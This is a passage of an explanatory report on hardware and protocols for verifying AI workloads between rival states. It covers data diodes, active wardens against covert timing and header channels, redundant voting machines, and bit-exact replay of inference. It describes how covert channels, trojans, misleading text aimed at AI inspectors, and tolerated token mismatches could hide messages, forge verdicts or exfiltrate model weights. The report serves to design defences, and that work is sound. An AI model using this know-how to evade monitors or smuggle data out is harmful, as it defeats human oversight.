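The verifier now depends on a gateway that its rival controls, and that gateway could change "violation" to "compliant". The second splitter returns a copy of the gateway's output to the verifier's machine, which can then detect such a change. This copy is a new input to the machine, so the fibre carrying it needs a data diode too.

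### How much a message's timing can reveal

Lee, Wang and Weatherspoon (2014), in *PHY Covert Channels*, hid data in the gaps between packets on a 10-gigabit network. They varied the gaps by less than a microsecond and sent the data across nine routing hops and thousands of miles. They reached 81 kilobits per second with fewer than 10 percent of the bits wrong, an error rate that error-correcting codes can repair. Ordinary software at the endpoints could not detect the changes. Cankaya quotes their theoretical limit of 81,913 bits per second for a 1-gigabit-per-second stream of 1,518-byte packets, which is about one hidden bit per packet.

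An evaluation environment sends far fewer packets, but each one can carry more information if the sender controls when it leaves. A verdict that can leave at any microsecond within a given second has a million possible departure times, enough to encode almost 20 bits. If the gateway releases results only at noon each day, the machine controls only whether a result is ready, which can encode at most one bit a day.

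Wardens that remove timing signals already exist. An active warden is a device that intercepts network traffic and changes it to destroy hidden messages. Xing, Kang and Chen (2020) built one, called NetWarden, on a programmable switch with 100-gigabit-per-second ports. In their tests, an attacker tried to leak a 2,048-bit encryption key by varying the gaps between packets. Without a defence, the receiver correctly decoded more than 80 percent of the hidden bits when the variations exceeded 20 microseconds, and nearly all of them when the variations exceeded 400 microseconds. With NetWarden, the rate fell to about 50 percent, no better than guessing. NetWarden's normal processing delayed packets by only 3 to 101 nanoseconds. The tests used variations of at least 5 microseconds, so they don't directly cover the finer signals that Lee and colleagues used.

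NetWarden preserves speed by delaying packets only on connections that a statistical test marks as suspicious. This is a weakness because existing detection methods do not work reliably across different applications, as Li and Song (2026) found in *Evaluating and mitigating network covert channels in diverse traffic contexts*. An evaluation environment can avoid the problem by delaying every message. *NetShaper* (2024) describes a system that takes this approach on busier networks. The system reshapes the size and timing of packets to give a mathematical privacy guarantee. Operators can choose a stronger guarantee, but it requires more bandwidth and adds more delay.

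### The Secure Gateway Device

The most detailed published design based on these principles is the Secure Gateway Device, a network tap that Cankaya and colleagues propose. They designed it for the traffic of a whole data centre, not for an evaluation environment. Its active warden mostly protects the verifier, because the device's main purpose is to stop the prover from smuggling out the results of secret workloads. The device also checks its hash output to protect the prover.

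The warden rewrites packet headers, which contain fields that a sender can fill in freely. A customer who chooses between connecting from port 5000 and port 5001, for example, sends one bit with each request. At a thousand requests per second, that is about 10 megabytes a day. The warden replaces the port with a random number and keeps a table so that replies still reach the right place. It can set other fields, such as padding, to zero.

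Some fields have to remain unpredictable, because outsiders could otherwise hijack connections. But a party that chose the random numbers alone could hide messages in them. The design therefore uses a coin-flip protocol:

1. The prover's device and the verifier's device each choose a number and publish only its hash.
2. Once both hashes are out, both devices reveal their numbers, and each checks the other's number against its hash.
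3. They combine the numbers bit by bit. The result has a 1 wherever the two bits differ and a 0 wherever they agree, so 1011 and 0110 give 1101.

Neither party can steer the result, because each committed to its number before seeing the other's. The devices prepare these numbers in bulk, and the warden has to use them in order so that it can't pick a convenient one. Both parties check the warden's choices through splitters. However, the party that reveals second learns the result first and could fake a fault to avoid a result it dislikes, so the parties would have to keep count of such faults.

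The device sends hashes to the verifier. The prover recomputes these hashes and controls when they leave, and the verifier's hash processor checks that the prover has not altered them. Even correct hashes can leak information.

The first is guessing what was hashed. If each hash covered a single token (a word or part of a word) in a standard wrapper, the verifier could hash all of the roughly 200,000 possible tokens and find the match. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that one specialised chip could recover meaningful sequences of fewer than seven tokens within a month. Hashing about 100 packets together prevents this.

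The order in which the hashes arrive can also encode information. Ten hashes can arrive in more than 3.6 million orders, enough to encode almost 22 bits. Cankaya would require the hashes to follow the original order of the traffic and to be delivered in batches at fixed intervals. A similar rule would suit a verdict that lists several suspicious records.

The warden does not remove all hidden capacity. In an example from Cankaya and colleagues, it collects packets for 10 milliseconds on a link of 100 gigabits per second. Up to 625,000 small packets fit into that window, so the packet count alone can encode about 19 bits per window, or 1,900 bits per second. The order of packets from different connections could carry much more. Fixing both the number of packets per connection and their order removes most of this capacity, but the prover could still send information by faking hardware failures.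 Cankaya and colleagues estimate that this would leak about one kilobit a day from a cluster of 200,000 chips. That leak is tolerable for a data centre but would be too large for an evaluation environment.

The environment's links are easier to clean, though. Xing and colleagues eliminated several header channels, but they only reduced another, which uses the field for how much data a receiver is ready to accept, from 16 bits per packet to 2. Their attacker could still have leaked the 2,048-bit key in 1,024 packets. A one-way link has no such field, because nothing comes back from the receiver. *Optimization of Warden Network Functions for Mitigating Network Covert Channels* (Litzinger, Keller and Caviglione, 2025) explains that a general warden is hard to design because defences are closely tied to particular hiding methods. For a short verdict, it is simpler to use a fixed format with no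 free fields.

NetWarden is tested hardware, but its designers assume that everyone trusts the warden. The Secure Gateway Device does not need that assumption, but so far it exists only as a Python simulation, which handled about 39 megabits per second. That would be ample for verdicts, but it is still unclear whether the mutual checks would withstand a determined attack on real hardware. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months.

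### Getting an alarm out

If the gateway changes the verdict, the verifier's machine can detect this by comparing the returned signal with its own, but it can only send a warning through the same gateway. Cankaya raises this problem for the network taps and asks what alarm channel could withstand an attack by a state. A separate alarm line would be another output to guard, since deliberate false alarms can carry messages.

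Silence can partly substitute for an explicit tamper alert. If verdicts are due at fixed times, the machine can stop producing them when it detects tampering, and the verifier will notice the gap. But a gap could also mean that the laser has broken or that the machine is deliberately using silence to send a signal.

Silence also works as a signal only if the prover can't forge the missing verdicts. The machine could sign each verdict with a secret key, but many signature schemes let the signer choose a random number, which could hide a message, so the parties would need a scheme in which each verdict has exactly one valid signature. Cankaya also suggests that the taps sign a running summary of all the hashes they have sent, which would later reveal whether the prover had dropped any messages. He has not decided where the verifier's end of the link should be, and asks whether a representative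 device near or inside the prover's facility would make it easier to secure.

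## Redundant machines that check one another

The splitters and the gateway can show that a verdict was not altered as it left the environment, but not that it was correct. To check correctness, Cankaya relies on comparing the verdicts of the prover's, the verifier's and the third party's clusters before any result leaves. He treats three clusters as the minimum and wants them to come from different supply chains and use different hardware and software.

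This arrangement needs no shared referee. With the parts already described, the verifier's machine could sign and send the verdict, and the prover's gateway could forward it only if it matches the result from the prover's own machine, so each side would have a veto. Exact agreement is realistic because a verdict is short and has a fixed format. However, different chips can round numbers differently during the recomputation, and the design has to correct for that.

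### What agreement gives each side

Suppose the verifier challenges a conversation in which a model helped someone commit fraud. The prover has rigged its own machine to return "compliant" and has persuaded the third party to rig its machine too. The verifier's machine still returns "violation", so the outputs differ and the false "compliant" is not released. The prover has the same protection against the verifier. If the verifier's machine replaces a hash in the verdict with part of an encryption key, the prover's machine will compute a different verdict, and the altered one will not be released.

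Under this unanimity rule, a party can block a false or altered result as long as its own machine works. The third machine matters if the party's own machine fails or an opponent takes it over.

However, agreement shows only that the machines ran the same program correctly. If malicious screening software hides a secret in its choice between two ordinary-looking verdicts, all three machines will compute the same verdict and the comparison will pass. The prover has to find the trick while reviewing the code, before signing it. Likewise, text that misleads an AI inspector could mislead all three copies of that inspector.

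### Unanimity or a majority

The veto also allows a dishonest party to block a true verdict. A prover that has broken the rules can prevent a "violation" verdict by making its own machine return something else. When the disagreement triggers an investigation, investigators can start with the third machine's result. If the third machine and the verifier's machine both returned "violation" while the prover's returned "compliant", they have reason to suspect the prover. This does not prove the prover cheated, because the two matching machines might share a bug, or the third party might be helping the verifier.

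A two-of-three majority rule would remove the veto, but it would give the third party the deciding vote. The third party could then work with the prover to release a false "compliant" result, or with the verifier to release a message containing the prover's secrets.

The table compares the two rules for accidental faults. For illustration, it assumes that each machine fails independently in 1 percent of audits and that all faulty machines return the same wrong answer.

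| | Unanimity | Two-of-three majority |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty machines needed to release a false verdict | 3 | 2 |
| Chance of releasing a false verdict | 0.0001% | 0.03% |
| Faulty machines needed to block a true verdict | 1 | 2 |
| Chance of blocking a true verdict | 3% | 0.03% |
| Verifier and third party can together release the prover's secrets | No | Yes |

Deliberate cheating makes the weakness of unanimity much worse, because a prover can make its own machine fail whenever it likes.

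Some transport systems also stop when their computers disagree. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) describes two. On the Airbus A310, two programs on different processors control the wing slats and flaps, and the system disconnects if their outputs differ by more than a set amount. A Swedish railway system around Gothenburg turned its signals red when its two programs gave different results. Stopping is safe in both cases, since the aircraft can land using backup procedures and the trains can wait. In an evaluation environment, stopping protects the prover's secrets, but a cheating prover may want the evaluation to stop.

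Unanimity still seems the better rule for releasing results, because the machines can repeat an audit after an accidental fault but nobody can take back a leaked secret. But when the machines disagree, the verifier depends heavily on an investigation that the prover cannot stall. The parties also need to limit retries, because a deliberate fault can carry information.

### Leaks that comparison does not stop

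Comparing outputs doesn't stop data from leaving by another path. Beaumont, Hopkins and Newby (2012) encountered this problem in *SAFER PATH*, when they designed a computer that could work safely with processors containing hardware trojans. Three processors run the same program, and a small trusted circuit allows a memory access only if at least two of them request it. A single infected processor therefore can't send data out through the memory or the official outputs.

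Because a trojan could still use other channels, Beaumont and colleagues also limited what each processor could see. Their prototype had ten groups of three processors and moved the program from group to group. In a test with an encryption key, no processor could access more than 32 bits of the generated key material at a time. An evaluation environment can't easily copy this defence, because the verifier's machine has to examine a whole record to judge it.

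Redundancy increases the prover's exposure because two machines it distrusts hold its plaintext. If each had an independent 1 percent chance of leaking through a side channel, the chance that at least one leaked would be 1.99 percent. A malicious machine could also store secrets while returning correct verdicts. Comparing the machines' verdicts would not reveal this, so the prover still needs the air gap to keep the secrets from getting out.

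### Whether the machines fail independently

Extra machines add little protection if the same flaw defeats all of them. Suppose a prover wants to forge a "compliant" result. Its own machine cooperates, so the prover has to defeat only the other two. If it could defeat each with an illustrative probability of 0.01, and the two failures were independent, its chance of defeating both would be 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001.

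Now suppose that a tenth of each machine's failures come from a cause that defeats both, such as a flaw in a library they share. Engineers call this a common-mode failure. The chance becomes

0.1 × 0.01 + (0.9 × 0.01)² = 0.001 + 0.000081 ≈ 0.0011,

or about eleven times as high. The shared causes account for more than 90 percent of the total. Adding another machine with the same shared weakness would lower the chance only to about 0.0010, while halving the share of common causes would lower it to about 0.0006. Once the parties have a few machines, it is more useful to make them different than to add more.

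Software engineers have studied this problem through N-version programming, in which separate teams write the same program from one specification and a vote selects the output. Knight and Leveson tested whether such programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program to determine from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Every program had to pass 200 acceptance tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared 241 output values per run with those of a reference program.

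Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst was correct on more than 99 percent of the inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, including two inputs on which eight programs failed. If the failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed together on only about 127 inputs, according to *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026).

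Different programmers had made the same mistakes. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases when precision is limited. More than one forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson found the common faults they examined in programs from both universities, and did not think the specification had caused them.

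The result started a long dispute. Algirdas Avizienis, one of the inventors of N-version programming, and several of his former students argued that a more rigorous process would have removed most of the faults before the programs were accepted. They also criticised the small size of the task, the limited testing and the use of a class project. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that their programs had failed less often than the programs whose failure rates the critics had published, and that the critics had never tested for independence. They also cited a NASA-led study by Eckhardt and colleagues, *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, which used 20 programs from four universities and also rejected independence.

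Neither side showed that redundancy was useless. In the original experiment, a single program failed on average with probability 0.0007 and a group of three with probability 0.00004, about 17 times less often. Strigini (2007) writes in *Achieving effective diversity between redundant software-based components* that all the empirical evidence points to some protection from diversity. But multiplying the programs' failure rates is the wrong way to calculate that protection. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that testing can't justify such a calculation for extremely reliable systems.

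### Code written by AI, and other shared causes

AI makes it easy to produce many versions of a program, but those versions may still fail on the same inputs. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the 1986 experiment in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, using AI coding agents in place of students. They combined five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages to produce 69 versions, of which 48 passed the acceptance tests. On a million inputs, two or more versions failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if they had failed independently.

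Using different vendors did not prevent shared failures. Among pairs of failing programs from different agent systems, 87 of 158 failed on exactly the same inputs. The most common error was to calculate the circle that passes through three points when the specification required the smallest circle that contains them.

Voting still reduced failures. Ron and colleagues formed all 17,296 possible groups of three programs, and the average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group. However, one very bad program, which failed 10,469 times, accounted for more than half of the single-program average. The worst groups still failed 419 times. Voting thus removed isolated mistakes much better than shared ones. The parties to an agreement could have the same problem if they all had AI write their evaluation software, even if each chose a different company's model.

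Shared tools and libraries can also create common causes of failure. A compromised compiler could insert a hidden backdoor into all three machines, even if separate teams had written the source code. A shared numerical library would give them all the same bugs.

Hardware has the same weakness. Beaumont and colleagues point out that physically identical processors are equally vulnerable to trojans. They want independent companies to design each version with different tools, and independent factories to make it using different manufacturing processes and cell libraries. An attacker would then need to organise large-scale collusion. Their prototype used 30 identical processor cores on a single chip, so it tested the voting but not the diversity. Their standard would be easier to meet for a small checking device than for an AI accelerator, which few companies can design or manufacture.

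Too much diversity also causes problems. If each party wrote its own inspector to judge whether a conversation assists a fraud, the inspectors would sometimes disagree about honest borderline cases. *N-Variant Systems* (Cox, Evans and colleagues, 2006) describes the same difficulty in earlier security systems that compared different web servers. The servers had to differ enough to react differently to an attack, yet be similar enough to agree on normal requests. It therefore makes sense for the machines in an evaluation environment to run the same agreed rules on different hardware and software, though an error in the rules would still affect every machine.

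### Protection against accidents and against attackers

Most redundant computers guard against accidents rather than attacks, which makes the long experience with them less reassuring. Tandem's Integrity S2, a fault-tolerant computer, had three synchronised processors and a majority vote. Cox and colleagues note that this protects against hardware faults but not against someone who exploits a software flaw, because all three processors run identical software. Cankaya likewise acknowledges that redundancy in aviation, railways and spaceflight typically addresses faults, not cyberattacks. Researchers have tried to extend redundancy to security. *Tolerance of Design Faults* (2011) describes one study that uses diverse redundancy against security vulnerabilities in commercial operating systems for aviation.

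An attacker can deliberately choose an input that would rarely occur by accident. In the 1986 experiment, eight programs failed together on only two of a million random inputs, which is rare enough for many purposes, but someone who knew one of those inputs could have triggered the failure every time. A cheating prover is well placed to do this because it controls much of the traffic that becomes evidence and can put the harmful input in every record it wants to hide.

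Cox and colleagues, who included John Knight, therefore built in diversity deliberately. They ran two copies of a program that accept the same inputs but use different memory addresses, which all start with 0 in one copy and with 1 in the other. Many attacks have to specify an exact address, which can be valid in only one copy, so the other crashes. A monitor detects the crash and withholds the output. In another version, every instruction has a tag that differs between the copies, so injected code will lack the correct tag in at least one copy. These defences hold even if the attacker knows how both copies work.

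The guarantee covers only certain types of attack. Some attacks use relative positions in memory instead of exact addresses, and others reuse instructions already in the program, so they don't need to inject code. Using different addresses also wouldn't stop misleading text from fooling an AI inspector. The system also relies on a trusted program to copy the inputs and a trusted monitor to compare the results. In Cankaya's design, a glass splitter copies the inputs, and the parties' own machines compare the results.

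Cox and colleagues first ran the copies on separate computers, but small differences, such as the time stamp or network address on a web page, could cause false alarms. An attacker could also use these differences to make the copies diverge unnoticed, so Cox's team moved both copies to one computer. Rival states can't do this with their three clusters, so they would have to remove such differences from the inputs and outputs. But each party could run several engineered copies inside its own cluster, where it controls everything. Running two copies with different memory addresses on a fully loaded web server cut the amount of data served by 48 percent, which an evaluation environment could tolerate.

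### Rehearsal and simultaneous success

Because a state can rehearse attacks on replicas, a figure such as 0.01 is better understood as the chance that the prover finds a working attack at all, rather than an independent 1 percent chance of success at each audit. An attack that works once will probably work again.

The prover can buy a commercial server, but it may find it hard to get a good replica of a machine that the verifier built from its own chips. The parties therefore face a trade-off, because standard commercial parts are easier to check for hidden transmitters but also easier for the prover to practise on.

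Redundancy still makes the attack more difficult, because the prover has to defeat both of the other machines at once. They receive identical bytes, so a single record must attack both and make them return the same forged verdict. Using a different processor in each machine makes this harder but not impossible. Cox and colleagues recall that a winning entry in a 1984 programming contest consisted of bytes that were valid machine code on two types of computer.

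If the attack works on only one of the two machines, the outputs disagree and the prover faces an investigation. Suppose that a rehearsed attack succeeds 99 percent of the time on the verifier's machine and 90 percent of the time on the third party's, and that all attempts are independent. The chance that it succeeds on both machines is about 89 percent in one audit, but only about 10 percent in 20 audits in a row. If the prover could raise the success rate to 99.9 percent on each machine, its chance of getting through all 20 would be about 96 percent.

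## Recomputing the workload on fast but untrusted hardware

Each party needs a machine it can trust, but rerunning large AI models requires accelerators, the specialised chips that train and run AI, which few countries can make. Cankaya therefore divides each party's machine into two parts. The instructor, a small, slow checker, makes the comparisons that security depends on. The executor is fast commercial hardware that does the heavy arithmetic and doesn't have to be trustworthy.

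The instructor does simple tasks, such as comparing bits, managing memory, reading file headers and checking that both states have signed a program before it runs. Engineers could build it from FPGAs, chips whose circuits the buyer configures after manufacture, and prove mathematically that its logic is correct. Cankaya thinks the instructor may be the only part of these checking systems that needs a custom design.

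### Hiding the expected answer

Suppose the prover claims that a certain model wrote a certain reply. While a model processes text, it produces large arrays of intermediate numbers called activations. The activations in the last layer, at the last token of the reply, depend on the whole calculation before them, so a hash of them can serve as a fingerprint of that calculation. The prover records this fingerprint.

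1. The instructor receives the full record and holds back the fingerprint.
2. It sends the executor the model, the prompt, the reply and the technical details of the original run.
3. The executor runs the model on this text and returns the activations.
4. The instructor hashes the activations and compares the result with the prover's fingerprint.

If the executor had the fingerprint, a trojan inside it could produce a match without running the model. Without the fingerprint, the trojan would have to guess a value that is typically 256 bits long. The executor can safely receive the reply because the instructor compares fingerprints, not text.

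This protection fails if the prover has planted the trojan and can send it a message. The prover supplies the technical details after the verifier has issued a challenge, and it could hide the expected fingerprint among them. For a 600-token reply, these details may include 600 numbers, which is ample room for a 256-bit fingerprint. The main defence is that the other parties obtain their executors from different sources, so the prover would have to plant trojans in those executors as well.

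The executor also holds the model weights and the conversation in plaintext and could leak them through side channels, so it has to stay behind the air gap. It could return a wrong result on purpose and make an honest record fail. A bug in the instructor would be worse, because it could make the party's whole cluster accept a false record.

Screening programs are harder to protect. When a program checks whether a conversation assists a fraud, the instructor has no claimed answer to compare with the result, so a compromised executor can return "compliant" every time. The instructor can confirm that both states signed the program, but the instructor is too simple to check whether the executor ran it correctly. The parties therefore have to compare results from several unrelated executors.

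### Earlier designs with a small trusted checker

Cankaya's closest precedent is TrustGuard, in which a small device called a sentry sits between an untrusted processor and the outside world. The sentry repeats the processor's arithmetic and control instructions on its own circuits and compares the results. It uses cryptographic codes to check that data from memory is genuine and current. The sentry releases an output only after every result it depends on has passed these checks.

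The untrusted processor still handles scheduling and memory management, which account for most of a processor's complexity, so the sentry needed only 3,543 lines of hardware description code, which specifies a circuit. Cankaya considers this short enough for a formal proof of correctness. The sentry's designers tested the system in simulation and built a prototype sentry on an FPGA.

TrustGuard assumes that everyone trusts a single sentry, and that the sentry can keep a key secret from the processor. It would also be hard to scale up to AI hardware, because a modern accelerator can perform about a thousand trillion operations a second, and a small circuit could not repeat them all. Cankaya's instructor avoids this work by checking only the final result.

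In SAFER PATH, a design by Beaumont and colleagues, untrusted processors vote. The design needs neither a claimed answer nor a second calculation by the checker, so it could also cover screening programs. It assumes that the voting circuit is trustworthy and that no trojan affects a majority of the processors.

### Why honest machines disagree

These comparisons work only if honest machines produce the same result, but AI hardware often doesn't. Computers keep a limited number of digits and round after each step, so the order of an addition can change its result. For example, a machine that keeps three significant digits gets 100 if it starts with 100 and adds 0.4 twice, but 101 if it adds the two 0.4s together first.

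- If it adds 100 and 0.4 first, it gets 100.4 and rounds to 100. Adding the other 0.4 gives 100.4 again, which also rounds to **100**.
- If it adds 0.4 and 0.4 first, it gets 0.8. Adding 100 gives 100.8, which rounds to **101**.

Accelerators divide long sums among thousands of circuits, and different chips divide them differently, so their results can differ. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes other causes of disagreement. A chip may round either once or twice when it multiplies two numbers and adds a third. Apple's graphics chips treat the numbers closest to zero as exactly zero, while NVIDIA's normally keep them.

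A language model chooses each token by comparing scores, so a tiny difference in those scores can change a close choice, which may change the rest of the reply. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which a model received the same prompt 1,000 times and produced 80 different replies, even though it always chose the token with the highest score.

### What a tolerance lets through

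The simplest solution is to accept small differences. Karvonen and colleagues do this with a statistical test. The checker and the company running the model share a seed, the starting value for the random numbers used to choose tokens. The checker runs a trusted copy of the model on the prompt and reply together, which is typically three to five times as fast as generating the reply again. At each position, it adds the shared random numbers to the model's scores, finds the token it would have chosen, and measures how far below that token the company's token scores.

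More than 98 percent of tokens matched exactly in honest runs. If a company had secretly reduced its model's weights to 4 bits each, a common way to save money, the test could detect this almost perfectly after 300 tokens. It needed only 2 tokens when the company also supplied compressed activations.

The test was less sensitive when the honest runs came from different types of chip. For one model with 30 billion parameters, the standard score could no longer reliably detect a small change in temperature, the setting that controls how randomly the model chooses tokens. Other ways of combining the scores restored good detection.

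Karvonen and colleagues also point out that matching activations do not prove that the model wrote the text, because someone could write any reply, run the model on it and record the correct activations. The instructor would therefore also have to check the choice of tokens, using the recorded seed and settings.

A test with some tolerance works well against a company that cuts corners on every reply, but hiding a message takes much less room to deviate from the correct output. Suppose the checker would accept either of two tokens at 2 percent of positions. A cheat can send one bit at each of these positions by choosing between the two tokens. A service that produces 10 billion tokens a day could then send out 200 million bits, or 25 megabytes, each day without failing a check.

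*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) studies this channel as a way to steal model weights. If a checker tolerates mismatches of any kind, the attacker can pick any token at those positions. With a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens, each mismatch could carry more than 17 bits. Rinberg and colleagues estimate how likely ordinary rounding differences are to produce each token, and flag unlikely tokens.

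On a 30-billion-parameter model, checking randomly selected records reduced the information an attacker could send to less than 0.5 percent, with a false-alarm rate below 1 percent. Stealing a one-terabyte model would take an estimated 200 days or more instead of about one. These results assume that the checking server is trustworthy, the logs are secure, there are no side channels and the attacker can't predict which records will be checked.

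This is a large improvement for a company protecting its weights, but under an agreement between rivals, the prover would still have a hidden channel through the network taps. A tolerance could also lead three honest machines in the evaluation environment to reach different verdicts on a borderline record.

### Reproducing every bit

Cankaya (2026) argues in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* that a tolerance is unnecessary because most of these differences are predictable. He ran unmodified versions of two widely used programs, vLLM and Hugging Face Transformers, on rented NVIDIA chips. Under fixed conditions, repeated runs matched in every bit, even on different chips of the same type. The verifier needs five pieces of information to reproduce a run.

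| What the prover records | Why it affects the result |
|---|---|
| Chip type | The circuits fix the order of small sums and the approximations for functions such as exponentials |
| Exact model weights, in the number format used | They enter every calculation |
| Parallel layout (how the model is divided among chips) | It determines how chips split and combine sums |
| Software versions and any custom code | They determine the order of larger sums |
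| Batch size (how many requests the chips process together) at each step | It can make the software choose a different calculation routine |

Only the batch size changes while the model is running, so the prover usually has to log just one extra number per step. If a server reads new prompts and writes replies in the same step, the prover also has to log the length and status of each request. The table covers only the model's arithmetic, so the verifier also needs the seed and settings such as temperature to reproduce the choice of tokens.

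Some routines can't be reproduced from any practical record because they let many groups of calculations add to the same total in whatever order they finish, so the result can change from run to run. In his tests of inference, Cankaya found this only in certain routines for weights compressed to integers. The same compressed model, Qwen3 8B, gave varying results with one routine and identical results with another, so the prover can avoid the problem by choosing suitable software.

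Cankaya also wrote a program that runs on an ordinary processor and imitates how NVIDIA chips round numbers. He tested it on Qwen3 4B, a small language model. For a text of 4,000 tokens, all 71 million intermediate numbers he compared from one of the model's attention blocks, which relate the tokens to one another, matched exactly. The program also exactly reproduced the results of the model's other main type of block on four types of chip. Parties with different processors could therefore agree on every bit without owning the prover's chips.

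The imitation is slow, but the verifier needs to replay only a small sample. Cankaya's example is 3,200 exchanges of 6,000 tokens each, from a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token. The arithmetic alone would take about three large server processors a day, and he expects the imitation to require at least ten times as much computation. The program is a proof of concept and does not yet cover training, chips from other makers, or mixture-of-experts models, which include most leading models and use only some of their parameters for each token.

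Exact rounding can also help reveal when a prover secretly adds a request to a batch, because changing the batch size often changes the last digits of the other results. But in Cankaya's tests, some neighbouring batch sizes, such as 4 and 5, sometimes gave identical results. Batch size also made no difference when the model was reading prompts of more than about 4,000 tokens. The prover could therefore hide some extra requests without changing the recorded numbers.

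### Finding the machine that made the error

Another approach is to make every machine add in the same order. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) presents a software library, RepOps, that does this. When RepOps multiplies two matrices, it calculates the entries of the result in parallel but adds the terms of each entry in a fixed sequence.

The fixed order slows computation. On an NVIDIA A100 chip, a Llama model with 1 billion parameters took 58 percent longer to run and 67 percent longer to train than with standard software. On the smaller T4 chip, it took 218 percent longer to run and 374 percent longer to train. This version of RepOps worked only on single chips and only with 32-bit numbers, while most AI systems use shorter numbers to save time and memory.

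Exact results also make disagreements easier to resolve. If two machines report different results for the same training job, a referee can find the error in three steps.

1. Both machines send hashes of their intermediate states, and the referee finds the first training step after which the hashes differ.
2. Both machines send hashes for every operation in that step, and the referee finds the first operation on which they disagree.
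3. If the machines started that operation with the same inputs, the referee repeats it and rejects the machine with the wrong output.

The referee needs only about a hundredth of the computing resources required to run the model. It accepts the correct result as long as at least one machine is honest, but can accept a false result if every machine is dishonest.

In the evaluation environment, each party's instructor could act as its own referee. This would also help when the screening program is a language model, because the referee could check a disputed verdict one operation at a time. The instructor would then have to multiply matrices, which would make it more complex than a device that only compares bits. The procedure could identify the faulty machine, but investigators would still have to find out whether the cause was a defect or an attack.

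### The dispute over cost

A reader of the forum version of Cankaya's overview objected that exact replay places demands on the whole software stack. A single unpredictable component breaks the replay, some of the code is proprietary, and any update can change the results. The reader expected this burden to slow both honest and forbidden work and drive both onto unmonitored hardware.

Cankaya replied that predictable results are already normal for inference, which means running a finished model. He cited DeepSeek-V4, whose inference code gives the same result at any batch size, and argued that developers want this property because it makes training more stable. The reader accepted the point for inference.

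Estimates of the slowdown vary. Cankaya cites a throughput loss of about 20 percent for an earlier set of routines that give the same result at any batch size, while DeepSeek reports minimal overhead. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) gives a figure of about 34 percent for SGLang, another program for running models. *LLM-42* (2026) describes a way to save time by enforcing exact results only for the requests that need them, but this would not help a prover much because the verifier may later challenge any request. Recording the batch size avoids most of the slowdown.

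The objection about updates is stronger. Cankaya found that the model's internal values differed by 1 to 5 percent between versions 11.8 and 12.1 of NVIDIA's software. The evaluation environment would therefore have to keep every old software version, or an exact imitation, for as long as the verifier can challenge records made with that version.

### Replaying training

The reader still considered training much harder to check. Each training step changes the weights that the next step uses, so a verifier can't replay a step without the exact state of the model just before it. Some common training routines also add numbers in an unpredictable order. Developers can switch to predictable versions, but according to *DASH* (2026), doing so for one widely used attention routine lowers throughput by up to 37.9 percent. The scheduling method in *DASH* makes the slow part of that routine up to 1.28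 times as fast.

Newer work shows that a verifier can check individual training steps. Donaghy and colleagues at the company Gensyn trained Open-1B, a model with 1.6 billion parameters, on 400 billion tokens, using 48 NVIDIA H100 chips for about 28 days. They fixed the order of the training data and of every addition, both within and between chips. An auditor can repeat any step on a single device, even one with a different type of chip, and check that every bit matches.

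To allow such checks, the prover has to save the model's state regularly. With a common training method, this state includes the weights and about twice as much other data. For a model with 70 billion parameters stored as 32-bit numbers, each saved copy would be 840 gigabytes.

Replaying a step also takes time. Open-1B needed about 30 seconds per step on 48 chips, so a single chip of the same speed would need about 24 minutes. If a 30-second step had used 100,000 chips, a rack of 72 would need almost 12 hours to repeat it.

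The larger burden falls on the original training run. Open-1B trained about five times as slowly as it would have with optimised standard software. Cankaya expects governments and companies to accept verification only if it costs less than 10 percent as much as the monitored hardware, so a fivefold slowdown would be far too expensive.

Guaranteeing identical results takes far fewer resources on only one type of chip. The instructor-executor design lets the parties use a single type, because they can use the prover's type of chip as an executor without trusting it. But if all three clusters used the same chip design, a single trojan could affect them all. Gensyn's method allows different chips, but it relies on the company's proprietary library. To avoid sharing that library's bugs, each party would have to write its own version that follows the same rounding rules.

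Cankaya suggests starting with the verification of inference. Until methods for training are ready, he would rely on audits of finished models.

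## Minimal disclosure: limiting what the verifier learns

In Cankaya's design, the machines replay and screen the records, then return only hashes. These are the hashes the verifier challenged or, if the audit finds a problem, the hashes of the suspect records. The verifier already has all of these hashes, so it learns only which ones the machines returned.

Such a short message leaves little room for a hidden secret and makes the machines' outputs easy to cross-check. If each machine instead wrote a paragraph explaining its verdict, honest machines could produce different wording and the cross-check would fail.

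Even a list of hashes needs a fixed format. Suppose the verifier challenges 100 records. If the machines may name any combination of suspect records, there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible messages, so one message can carry 100 bits. If they may name at most one record, there are 101 possible messages, and one message can carry less than 7 bits.

### How much an answer can reveal

An answer with k possible values can distinguish between at most k possibilities, so it carries at most log₂ k bits. A series of n such answers has kⁿ possible versions and therefore carries at most

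log₂(kⁿ) = n · log₂ k bits.

No encoding can beat this limit, provided that the verifier learns nothing in other ways, such as from the timing of the answers.

An answer with four possible values carries up to 2 bits, so 128 answers could carry a 256-bit encryption key. Leaking the weights of a model with 70 billion parameters, stored at 8 bits per parameter, would take 280 billion answers, or more than 760 years at a million answers a day. Small outputs therefore protect model weights very well but protect short secrets much less.

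How much the verifier can learn depends on both the number of answers and their size. Cankaya expects the system to screen millions of workloads a day. If each one received its own "pass" or "fail", the verifier would get millions of bits a day, enough to encode thousands of encryption keys.

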